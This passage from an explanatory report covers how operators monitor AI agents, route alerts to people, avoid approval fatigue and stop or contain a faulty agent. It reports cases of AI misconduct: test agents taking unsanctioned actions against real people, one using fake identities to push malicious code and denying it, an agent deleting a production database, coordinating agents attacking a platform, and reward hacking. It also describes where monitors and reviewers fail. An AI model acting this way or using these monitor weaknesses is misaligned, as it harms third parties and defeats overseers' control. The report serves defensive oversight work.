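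Defenders of the practice answer that the most capable model is the most likely to understand what another capable model is doing. An older model may be more independent, but it may also miss something subtle. They add that the misbehaviour seen so far has mostly come from models trying too hard to finish a task, and a monitor whose task is to find misbehaviour doesn't have that reason to hide it. The absence of top-level alerts at OpenAI can't settle the argument, because the argument is about whether to trust the monitor that would have raised them.

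Both sides could accept a mixture in which the strongest available model reads everything and a model from another developer reads a sample. The federal agencies recommend something similar for investigations. National Law Review reports that they want operators to have people verify key facts and to cross-check those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident. The shop can easily buy access to a second developer's model, but it would then have to share its customers' messages with another company. A laboratory would have to share secret code, so it has more reason to hesitate.

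A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning has another weakness, because that reasoning may not reveal what drives the agent's actions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that reasoning had become less reliable to monitor. The reasoning is still worth reading, since it may show a plan to evade a limit, which is useful evidence. But an operator should not clear an agent because its reasoning looks innocent, and the monitor should compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

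### What agents report about themselves

An agent can alert people itself by asking a question, declining to continue or reporting that it has made a mistake. The support agent might write to staff, "This customer's order does not exist; I have not replied." Such a report can arrive before any harm occurs and describe a situation that no rule covers. But an agent that believes it is right will not send one, and the support agent had no doubts to report on the Tuesday in question.

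There is little public data on how often agents stop and ask, or try to abandon a task. In Anthropic's replays, a model that had once stopped usually carried on, which suggests that a single stop is weak evidence of what an agent will do next time. The shop can, however, count its own handovers. If the agent normally passes 300 conversations a day to staff, the count should vary by chance by about 17 either way. A fall to 240 would suggest that the agent has begun to answer questions it used to pass on, which is worth checking even if nobody has complained.

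Operators should give an agent's admissions much more weight than its denials. If the agent reports that it opened the wrong order, an engineer can check the claim against the order system in a minute, so taking it seriously requires little effort. The engineer learns almost nothing from a report that all is well. Parnes, in TechRadar, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Eurasia Review likewise argues that a fluent explanation can't replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of people affected.

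### Reports from staff and outsiders

Staff notice problems that nobody designed a monitor to find. A warehouse worker at the shop might wonder why customers are returning opened kettles with printed emails that promise a refund. Her report would be accurate, but it would arrive days after the emails were sent, and it might not arrive at all if she doesn't know that an AI agent wrote them or whom to tell. The shop needs one well-known address for such reports and somebody to read them.

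Customers can report faults sooner, but they tend to report only the ones that hurt them. If the agent refuses a valid refund, the customer will probably complain within hours, but if it promises too much, the customer has good reason to stay quiet. So complaints would have been a poor signal on that Tuesday, and the shop shouldn't take customers' silence as evidence that the emails are correct.

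In July 2026, outsiders saw an agent's misconduct first-hand but had little chance of telling its operator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times. AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to an AISI statement quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. AISI declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. It found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

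In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent wrongly believed the project was connected to its exercise. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and posted under a second identity to vouch for its own work. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

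The two human defences, the bystander and the maintainer, were not part of AISI's monitoring. Both people understood what the code would do, but the agent used false names, so they had little chance of working out whom to call. AISI learned of the trouble separately, through what Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes as general monitoring of network traffic. By October, according to Eurasia Review, AISI had said its defences included extra network isolation and real-time monitoring.

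The figure of 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary products, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but most belonged to a few related chains of behaviour by one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News adds that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic found out-of-scope actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

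The federal agencies include inbound reporting channels, which let others contact an operator about its agents, among their preparations. For the shop, this could be a line at the foot of each email that says an AI system wrote it and gives an address for reporting problems. Messages to that address must go to a person, because the agent might otherwise answer a complaint about itself, and the AISI case shows how badly that can go. The channel also depends on someone seeing the agent's message. Anthropic's false murder tip in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. The police were unlikely to report it because their spam filter had caught it.

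### Where to watch

An operator can collect these signals at several points. The agencies name four layers, which would have shown very different things on the shop's bad Tuesday:

| Layer | What the operator can record there | The refund promises |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning and drafts | The promise itself, and perhaps the reason for it |
| Harness | Tool calls, including refused ones | A normal instruction to send a reply |
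| Host | Programs and files on the machine that runs the agent | Nothing unusual |
| Network | Connections to other computers | Nothing unusual |

An operator that watched only the lower two layers would have missed the fault. In the AISI case, by contrast, the first alarm came from the network. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may miss unauthorised agent actions. ExecutiveGov reports that they also wanted records of the agent's reasoning.

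Parnes complains that this list omits identity, which is a substantive gap. The system that receives a request writes the identity records, so an agent that has damaged its own logs may still leave an accurate record with the email provider. When a vendor runs the agent, the vendor keeps the trajectory, so identity records are often the only ones held by the company using the agent.

A specialist at BeyondTrust, another security vendor, views the same guidance more favourably, arguing that its strongest parts concern identity even though it seldom uses the word. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises, in Arabic, the BeyondTrust-sponsored article that contains this argument. Both readings can be right, because the agencies treat identity as something to restrict and withdraw but don't list it as something to monitor. Parnes has the better case on the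 practical point, since access records cost the shop little and can contradict the agent's own records.

Suppose the harness has logged 10,000 emails for the day and the email provider has logged 10,140. Something has sent 140 emails outside the harness, and no monitor of the agent's trajectories would have read them. This comparison works only if the agent has its own account. If it shares one with human colleagues, the provider's log can't show who sent what. Help Net Security describes the same problem with agents that exist for only seconds, since a security team may see the traffic without knowing which agent produced it. Under guidance described by TechInformed, operators would keep a registry of agents, tie each identity to an authorised role and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

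Identity records also leave out what an agent's messages say. On that Tuesday, they would have shown an authorised account sending authorised emails, but not what the emails promised.

### When to stop and when to look

Whether a signal justifies a stop depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm waiting could do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for controls to the stakes of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it. By its examples, the shop's modest agent needs more control than one might expect, because the paper classes sending communications as irreversible and counts access to personal data and communications that can create legal liability as high stakes.

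A rough calculation helps to set the response. Let *p* be the signal's precision, the share of its alerts that turn out to be real. Let *H* be the harm the agent would do while an engineer looks, and *C* the cost of stopping it for that time. Stopping first is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose checking the alert takes 30 minutes. A complete halt would delay about 208 emails, and if each delay costs the shop a dollar in goodwill, *C* is $208. The fault would produce about four wrong promises of $60, so *H* is about $250. The shop should halt all email only if the alert is at least 83% likely to be real. If it held back only the tenth of emails that promise refunds, *C* would fall to about $21, and an 8% chance that the alert is real would be enough to justify holding them. If every email could be wrong, *H* would rise to $12,500, and a 2% chance would justify a complete halt.

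Nobody will know these quantities so exactly, but the calculation gives sensible first responses for the shop:

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| A draft breaks a fixed rule | Block that email; look if breaches cluster |
| The agent touches a tripwire | Stop the agent at once |
| The provider logs emails that the harness did not | Stop the agent and suspend its account |
| Refund promises rise well above the baseline | Look |
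| The AI monitor flags one refund promise | Hold emails that promise refunds, then look |
| The AI monitor finds the same fault in many emails | Halt outgoing email |
| The agent asks for help | Pass that conversation to staff |
| The agent reports that it exceeded its limits | Hold actions of that kind and check the logs |
| A customer or employee reports a wrong email | Look, and search for others like it |

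A triggered tripwire justifies stopping the agent before anyone knows what it has done, because there are few innocent explanations and a failed limit may have exposed thousands of records. A rise in refunds is a weaker reason to stop the agent because it has many innocent explanations. The number of alerts of each kind that staff can read also limits where the shop can set its thresholds.

The loss of a signal also needs a response. If the AI monitor crashes, the shop will see no alerts, just as it would if nothing were wrong. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misbehaviour by agents. The monitor could send a signal every minute to confirm that it is running, and the shop could hold outgoing email if ten minutes pass without one. By then about 70 emails would have gone out unchecked, few enough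 for the monitor to check once it is running again. If the agent has interfered with the monitor, the shop should stop the agent immediately.

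## Getting an alert to a person who can decide

Suppose the shop's AI monitor now reads all 10,000 conversations a day instead of a 2% sample. It will find faults much sooner, but it will also raise far more alerts that somebody has to read. How much the shop gains depends on how many alerts are false, who receives them, and what happens when that person is asleep or no longer trusts the alerts.

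### Why rare events swamp reviewers

Say that 10 of the day's 10,000 trajectories are anomalous, and that the monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 anomalous trajectories. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. The shop gets about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real:

precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

At six minutes each, the alerts take an engineer about 11 hours to read, which is more than a working day. She would spend about ten of those hours on conversations in which nothing went wrong.

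Precision is low because anomalies are rare. If *b* is the share of trajectories that are anomalous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.001, so there are 999 harmless trajectories for every anomalous one, and even a small false alarm rate is enough to make most alerts false. Raising the catch rate to 100% would increase precision only to 9%, while halving the false alarm rate would increase it to 15%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 1,100 harmless trajectories.

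Low precision also limits what software can justifiably do before an engineer looks at an alert. By the earlier estimate for the refund fault, holding back emails that promise refunds is worthwhile if the alert is at least 8% likely to be real, while halting all email is worthwhile only if it is at least 83% likely. The monitor's alerts barely reach the 8% threshold, so they justify only holding back the emails that promise refunds.

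### Adding a second check

The shop can put a slower, more careful check between the monitor and the engineer. For example, a stronger model could read each flagged trajectory alongside the order and the refund policy. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones:

| Per day | Monitor alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9 | 8.55 |
| False alerts | 99.9 | 9.99 |
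| All alerts | About 109 | About 19 |
| Precision | 8% | 46% |
| Reading time | About 11 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Overall catch rate | 90% | 85.5% |

The engineer saves nine hours a day, and the shop misses an additional real alert about every two days, or roughly 164 a year. That trade-off is worth making for alerts about refund promises, but not for tripwire alerts, which are few and serious enough to go straight to a person.

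These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless trajectory that the monitor flagged than any other harmless one. This is optimistic, because both may flag the same harmless conversation, such as one in which the customer quotes an old refund policy. If the second check kept half the false alerts instead of a tenth, the engineer would receive about 59 alerts a day at 15% precision, and reading them would take nearly six hours. The shop should therefore measure the second check on alerts that the monitor has raised, because it could score much better on ordinary conversations.

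Anthropic searched its records in two stages for more cases like the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. At six minutes each, people would have needed 920,000 hours to read those 9.2 million. Anthropic reports that the search found all four incidents it already knew about. This is a useful test of the filter, but it can't show how many unknown incidents the first scan discarded.

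If something went badly wrong and the agent made 200 wrong refund promises in a day, the monitor and the second check together would pass on about 181 alerts. Of these, 95% would be real, but the engineer would need 18 hours to read them all. The alerting system should therefore group alerts that appear to share a cause and send her one alert with a rising count.

### What an alert must contain

The engineer may be reading the alert on her phone at three in the morning. She needs enough information to decide whether to leave the agent running, without first having to reconstruct what it was doing:

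| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer a customer who asked about returning an opened kettle |
| Limit crossed | Refunds must follow policy, which excludes opened goods |
| Evidence | The sentence that promises a refund, the policy clause, three similar emails since noon, and a link to the trajectories |
| Still running | The agent is sending about 417 emails an hour; software is holding those that promise refunds |
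| Proposed action | Keep the hold and search for earlier emails with the same promise |

*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends that alerts state which trigger condition has been met, so that staff don't lose time debating whether to act. Its example triggers are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage of five minutes. Both describe an agent that has stopped working, and the refund fault would have met neither. To also catch an agent that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, an operator needs triggers based on the scope statement.

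The evidence should come from the records of what the agent did. If the alert contains only a summary, the engineer has to rely on it, and it may be wrong in the same way as the monitor. The line about what is still running shows how urgent the decision is. The decision can wait until morning if the agent has finished its task, but not if it is still sending email.

A proposed action helps a tired engineer because she can accept or reject it instead of working one out herself. But she may accept it without thinking, so it is better to put the evidence first. The alert should also give the severity level, the deadline and the name of the next person to be called.

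The alert has to use a route that doesn't depend on the agent. If the shop sends alerts through its ordinary email system, halting outgoing email could silence them as well. AWS similarly warns that staff can't read a runbook, the written instructions for an emergency, if it is in a wiki that relies on the failing system. It recommends keeping runbooks in a separate location, with offline copies.

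### Who answers, and by when

An alert needs one named person to receive it first. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone on the list can reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with it. At the shop, the alert would travel like this:

1. The alerting system gives the event a provisional severity level and looks up who is on duty.
2. It phones the engineer and sends her the alert.
3. She acknowledges it, which makes her responsible for it and tells the others that she has it.
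4. If she doesn't acknowledge it in time, the system calls her backup, and then the manager of the service.
5. Whoever has acknowledged it decides whether to confirm, widen or lift any action that software has taken, and records why.
6. If nobody acknowledges it, a default takes effect that the shop chose in advance.

The deadlines should follow from the severity levels:

| Level | Called first | If nobody acknowledges | Decision due |
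|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Nobody; the alert joins the team's queue | The team's lead sees it the next working day | 1 working day |
| Moderate | Engineer on duty | Backup after 30 minutes, manager after 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Serious | Engineer and manager | Backup after 10 minutes, manager's deputy after 20 | 1 hour |
| Critical | Engineer, manager, security, legal and a senior executive | Each person's backup after 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

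These times suit an agent that sends one email every nine seconds. AWS recommends primary and backup contacts but lets each operator set the deadlines, which is sensible because a trading system and a support agent need very different deadlines.

The table has separate deadlines for acknowledging an alert and deciding what to do, because an acknowledgement normally stops the calls. If an engineer acknowledges the alert and falls back asleep, nobody else is called. The system should start calling again if she hasn't recorded a decision by the second deadline.

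Backup contacts make it much less likely that an alert goes unanswered. If each person has an 80% chance of answering in time, one person alone will miss one alert in five, while that person and two backups will all miss only one in 125. This assumes that they miss alerts for unrelated reasons, but they may all be on the same flight, or the phone network may fail. A backup should therefore work somewhere else, and the system should have a second way to reach people.

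Everyone on the list needs permission to stop the agent without asking anyone. The engineer in the refund-promise incident had that permission. If she had needed her manager's approval, wrong emails would have gone out for longer while she waited for him. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out. Permission to halt outgoing email doesn't help an engineer who has never been shown how to do it.

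The shop can't phone somebody for every alert. Even with the second check, 19 alerts a day means one every 78 minutes, day and night. If two of them are moderate or worse and only those trigger a call, while the rest go into the queue, an engineer can be on call for a week and still sleep. A shop too small to staff nights at all could restrict the agent during those hours, for instance by letting it answer questions about deliveries but leaving refunds until the morning.

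### If nobody answers

Eventually an alert will go unanswered. The agent will then carry on by default, unless the operator has set it to stop.

The argument for letting the agent continue after an alert is that most alerts are false and stopping also does harm. Customers wait, staff face a backlog, and a half-finished job may cause more trouble than a badly finished one. If every false alarm shuts down the service, managers will press for a less sensitive monitor, which may leave the shop less protected than before. Anyone who learns how to trigger an alert could take the service offline.

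But one of the two errors is easier for the shop to correct than the other. It can send a delayed email on Monday, but it can't undo a promise that a customer has already read. The cases in which nobody answers may also be the worst ones, since a fault that disables the agent's controls could disable the alerting system too. And if the engineer doesn't reply, the operator can't tell whether she looked and saw no problem or never saw the alert.

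In the example of the alert that arrives at six on a Friday evening, the agent sends about 577 wrong emails in total if it continues until somebody reads the alert at nine on Monday. If software halts all outgoing email as soon as the alert is raised, the total falls to about 50, but some 26,000 customers wait up to 63 hours for an answer. If the software holds only the emails that promise refunds, the total is again about 50, and about 2,600 emails wait. Some 525 of those contain the wrong promise, and the other 2,100 are correct.

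The best default for this fault is therefore to stop only the kind of action that looks wrong. A precision of 46% easily justifies holding refund emails, but a complete halt would need 83%. The default should be to stop everything when the shop can't tell which actions are affected, when one more harmful action could be irreversible, or when the agent has interfered with its monitor, because a narrow hold may miss the problem in those cases.

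In Anthropic's test environments, a classifier (a model trained to recognise particular behaviour) checks for attempts to escape the environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so the task stays ended even if nobody responds. Ending the task is an easy choice in a test, because a developer can run it again. It is harder in a service with customers waiting, although they wait less if human staff can take over the held emails.

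The deadlines are still necessary when the agent stops by default. Some of the held emails are correct, and delaying them does more harm the longer nobody looks. Operators who find that their agent regularly stays stopped all weekend will be tempted to switch the default off, so they need to fix the rota first.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order software. No AI was involved, but the case is a well-documented example of an automated system going wrong while nobody read its warnings. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

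Knight's order router split customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. A change in 2005 broke the count, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

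At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff about the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault.

Once trading began, the faulty server kept sending orders that had already been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, at an average loss of about $10 million a minute.

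Senior staff at Knight saw that something was wrong as the market opened. A large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, so staff had to know it already, and the tool fell behind when volumes were high. It raised no automatic alerts and wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

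The firm had no procedures for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

The emails contained evidence of the fault but little else an engineer would have needed. The message "Power Peg disabled" didn't include a limit, a consequence or an action, and it would have puzzled anyone who didn't remember a function retired nine years earlier. The emails went to a group, with no deadline for responding and no next person to alert if nobody did. Even so, staff had almost an hour and a half to ask what the message meant, and anyone who found out could have kept the router disconnected until it was fixed.

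The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses with a procedure for monitoring these messages, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. A monitoring procedure might not have worked, because automated systems send a lot of routine email and a rule that staff must read all of it would probably have lapsed within weeks. The lack of guidance seems the more serious failure, because staff knew about the losses as they happened but had no instruction to stop the system before investigating.

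### Why reviewers approve too much

Getting an alert to the right person doesn't help if she approves the agent's action without checking it. There is little public data on how engineers respond to alerts about agents, but there is a good deal on the closely related task of responding to coding agents, which often ask users for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

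Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This high rate proves little, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so people evidently do push back when asked about something that seems to need their judgement.

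Anthropic tested whether users would notice a dangerous request by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

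The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and testers refused only six of those. They should have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a person who reviews what an automatic check lets through may catch fewer problems than her own catch rate suggests. The shop's calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful for the same reason.

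Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and developers might take more care when their own code is at risk. Almost every request the testers saw was also harmless, whereas nearly half the alerts that pass the shop's second check are real, and people may look harder when they expect to find something. The fall from 17% to 5% is still a strong reason not to give one person a long run of similar decisions.

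Many developers also say that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, they probably overstate how careful people are. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

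People who tire of a check also find ways to remove it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time bypassed permission requests or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. An engineer tired of the shop's alerts could likewise mute them for a weekend.

People who receive fewer requests can still approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten actions that a model had picked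 out for review, including all seven overreaching ones, and approved 46.1% of those seven.

A third group wrote rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan cautions that this figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. The day was also fictional, and some of the overreach looked helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

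Participants in all three groups said they felt in control. The requests in Yan's study described each action plainly but didn't mention that it went beyond the task. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" is likely to ask whether insurance is a good idea, when they should be asking whether anyone told the agent to buy it. This supports putting the limit the agent crossed near the top of an alert. It's a reasonable guess that such alerts would lead to better decisions, but Yan didn't test them.

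People also tend to defer to a capable system because they assume it has good reasons. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Such trust is often justified, but it does not help people notice when a reliable agent goes wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out. The engineer at the shop should therefore approve the exact email that will go out, and the harness should block any other version.

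Anthropic's response is to ask people for approval less often and let the classifier decide. It reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This leaves the most contentious cases to a person, which is sensible only if she hasn't already spent the day approving routine ones.

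For the shop, software should decide routine cases, and the engineer should see few enough alerts to think about each one. Nineteen alerts a day is well below the 50 requests after which the testers had almost stopped refusing. If the number rises, the shop can share the alerts among more people or improve the second check, but asking one engineer to read faster would make her reviews worse.

### Flags dismissed as false alarms

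A reviewer can also be too quick to dismiss an alert as false. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that this had happened while it was training its own models. The alerts concerned training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for good results. A flawed environment may let the model earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to later misbehaviour.

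By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems arose faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Despite these efforts, it found cases where human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

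Anthropic doesn't report how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or why. Overload is a likely cause of wrong dismissals, and low precision adds to the overload. The shop's first monitor had 8% precision, so an engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time. She would have little way to tell which dismissals were wrong until a customer complained.

An engineer can wrongly dismiss more alerts than the shop would accept its software missing. The two automatic checks together catch 85.5% of anomalous trajectories. If the engineer then dismisses one real alert in five, the shop acts on only 68% of all anomalous trajectories. Correcting her mistakes would help more than replacing the monitor with a perfect one.

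Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Owners know their systems and can explain why an odd result is harmless, but they also want their work to stay in use, which gives them a reason to find such an explanation. At the shop, the person who wrote the agent's instructions should be able to comment on an alert about those instructions, but someone else should decide whether to dismiss it.

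Dismissing an alert should also require evidence. For an alert about a refund promise, the system could require the engineer to select the policy clause that allows the refund, which takes a few seconds but is impossible if no such clause exists. The dismissal should apply only to that email, because if it silenced later alerts of the same kind, one hasty decision could hide a fault for weeks. If similar alerts keep arriving, the system should reopen the case.

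Finally, a second person can reread a sample of the dismissed alerts without seeing the first reviewer's reasons. In the example, the engineer dismisses about 12 alerts a day, of which one or two are real. Rereading a tenth of the dismissals would take about seven minutes a day and find a wrongly dismissed alert roughly once every six days. That wouldn't catch a fault in time to prevent much harm, but it would show the shop within a week or two that its reviewer was dismissing real alerts.

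## Stopping the agent

An engineer who accepts that an alert is real still has to decide how much to stop. At the shop, software may already be holding the emails that promise refunds. She could hold only those emails, halt every email, or shut down the agent and any others like it. The stronger responses contain more kinds of fault but cause more disruption if the alarm is false.

### Seven responses

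NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, for near-misses as well as incidents. From mildest to strongest, the options are:

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost of a false alarm at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | One email | The agent, which may try another way | One customer waits for a person |
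| Require approval | Actions of one kind, until a person allows each | All other actions | About 800 refund emails a day wait for staff |
| Advise only | Everything the agent sends or changes | Reading orders and drafting replies | Staff check and send 10,000 emails a day |
| Pause | Every new step, while keeping the agent's state | Its credentials, and jobs it has handed to other systems | About 417 emails wait for each hour of the pause |
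| End the run | That run, for good | Other runs, which may have the same fault | Staff take over the conversation |
| Revoke credentials | Any use of the agent's accounts and keys | The model and harness, without access | An outage until somebody issues new credentials |
| Pause all similar agents | Agents that may share the fault | Unrelated agents | Every service those agents provide stops |

The order is approximate. A run at the shop is one conversation, so ending it is less disruptive than pausing the whole service. For a research agent that has worked for three days, ending the run is far more disruptive than pausing it.

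The severity scale already requires approval for moderate events and the last three responses for critical ones. For a minor event, blocking the action is enough. In a serious event, the shop can either limit the agent to advising staff or pause it. Customers wait less if the agent advises, because staff can check a draft faster than they can write a reply, but the agent can still read orders. If it has been opening other customers' orders, the shop needs to pause it.

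An agent may look for a way round a block, as OpenAI's coding agent did. The security vendor Check Point recommends offering the agent a safe alternative along with the refusal. At the shop, the harness could return the refund policy and suggest passing the customer to staff. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports that in Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative stopped attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no security controls. Those were research trials by a company that sells such controls. The shop should still count each refusal as a signal, or an agent that is redirected each time could keep attempting the same wrong promise without anyone noticing.

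Approval suits rare actions that nobody can undo. IT Brew describes an agent that deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. A person asked to approve the deletion would probably have refused, though someone who had already approved many harmless requests that day may not have read this one carefully.

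Software outside the model has to enforce any response. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing instruction to stop achieves little if the agent can keep using its tools. The shop's stop switch should therefore disable the harness's sending tool rather than add the word "stop" to the agent's instructions.

Revoking credentials works even when the harness is faulty, because the email provider itself rejects the agent's requests. Unless the agent has its own account, though, revoking its credentials also stops anything else that uses the account, such as the shop's order confirmations. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his experience leading the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents. He finds that AI systems create accounts and keys that never appear in responders'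 inventories, so responders can't tell which part of the business will fail when they revoke one. He recommends giving each identity a human owner and a tested plan for revoking it.

Parnes, in TechRadar, adds that credentials should be short-lived. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account behind it. After a revocation, the agent could send about 100 more emails if the shop's tokens last fifteen minutes, or 10,000 if they last a day.

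Pausing similar agents is justified because they may share the fault or be working together. According to National Law Review's summary, the federal practices call for automatically shutting down the affected trajectories, pausing similar agents and investigating whether those agents were involved. Ending one run would have done very little to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the investigation that Homeland Security News Wire cites.

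Under the agencies' advice, the operator decides which agents count as "similar". At the shop, these should include any agent that shares the faulty agent's model version, instructions, refund policy or credentials. If a second agent uses the same policy text to answer customers by chat, it should stop promising refunds until the engineer knows whether that text caused the fault. It can keep answering questions about deliveries.

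### Checking before or after an action

Most of these responses come too late to stop the action that raised the alarm, unless a check runs before the action and can block it. If the shop's monitor had read each email before the harness sent it, a 90% catch rate would have cut the wrong promises from 200 a day to 20, without waiting for a person. After-the-fact review, with a delay like OpenAI's 30 minutes, can't stop emails sent before its first alert.

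A blocking check delays harmless actions too. A customer waiting for an email won't notice a three-second delay, but the same delay on each of 200 actions would add ten minutes to a coding agent's session.

It can also need much more computing. Suppose each of those 200 actions adds 400 words to the trajectory. A review at the end reads 80,000 words once. A check that rereads the whole trajectory before every action reads

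400 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 8,040,000 words

A blocking check that rereads everything so far before each of *k* actions of equal length reads (*k* + 1) ÷ 2 times as much as a single review, which here is about 100 times as much. Storing the results of earlier reading reduces the cost, as does checking only the actions that could do harm. The shop's agent takes only one such action per conversation, so a blocking check on its emails costs about the same as a review.

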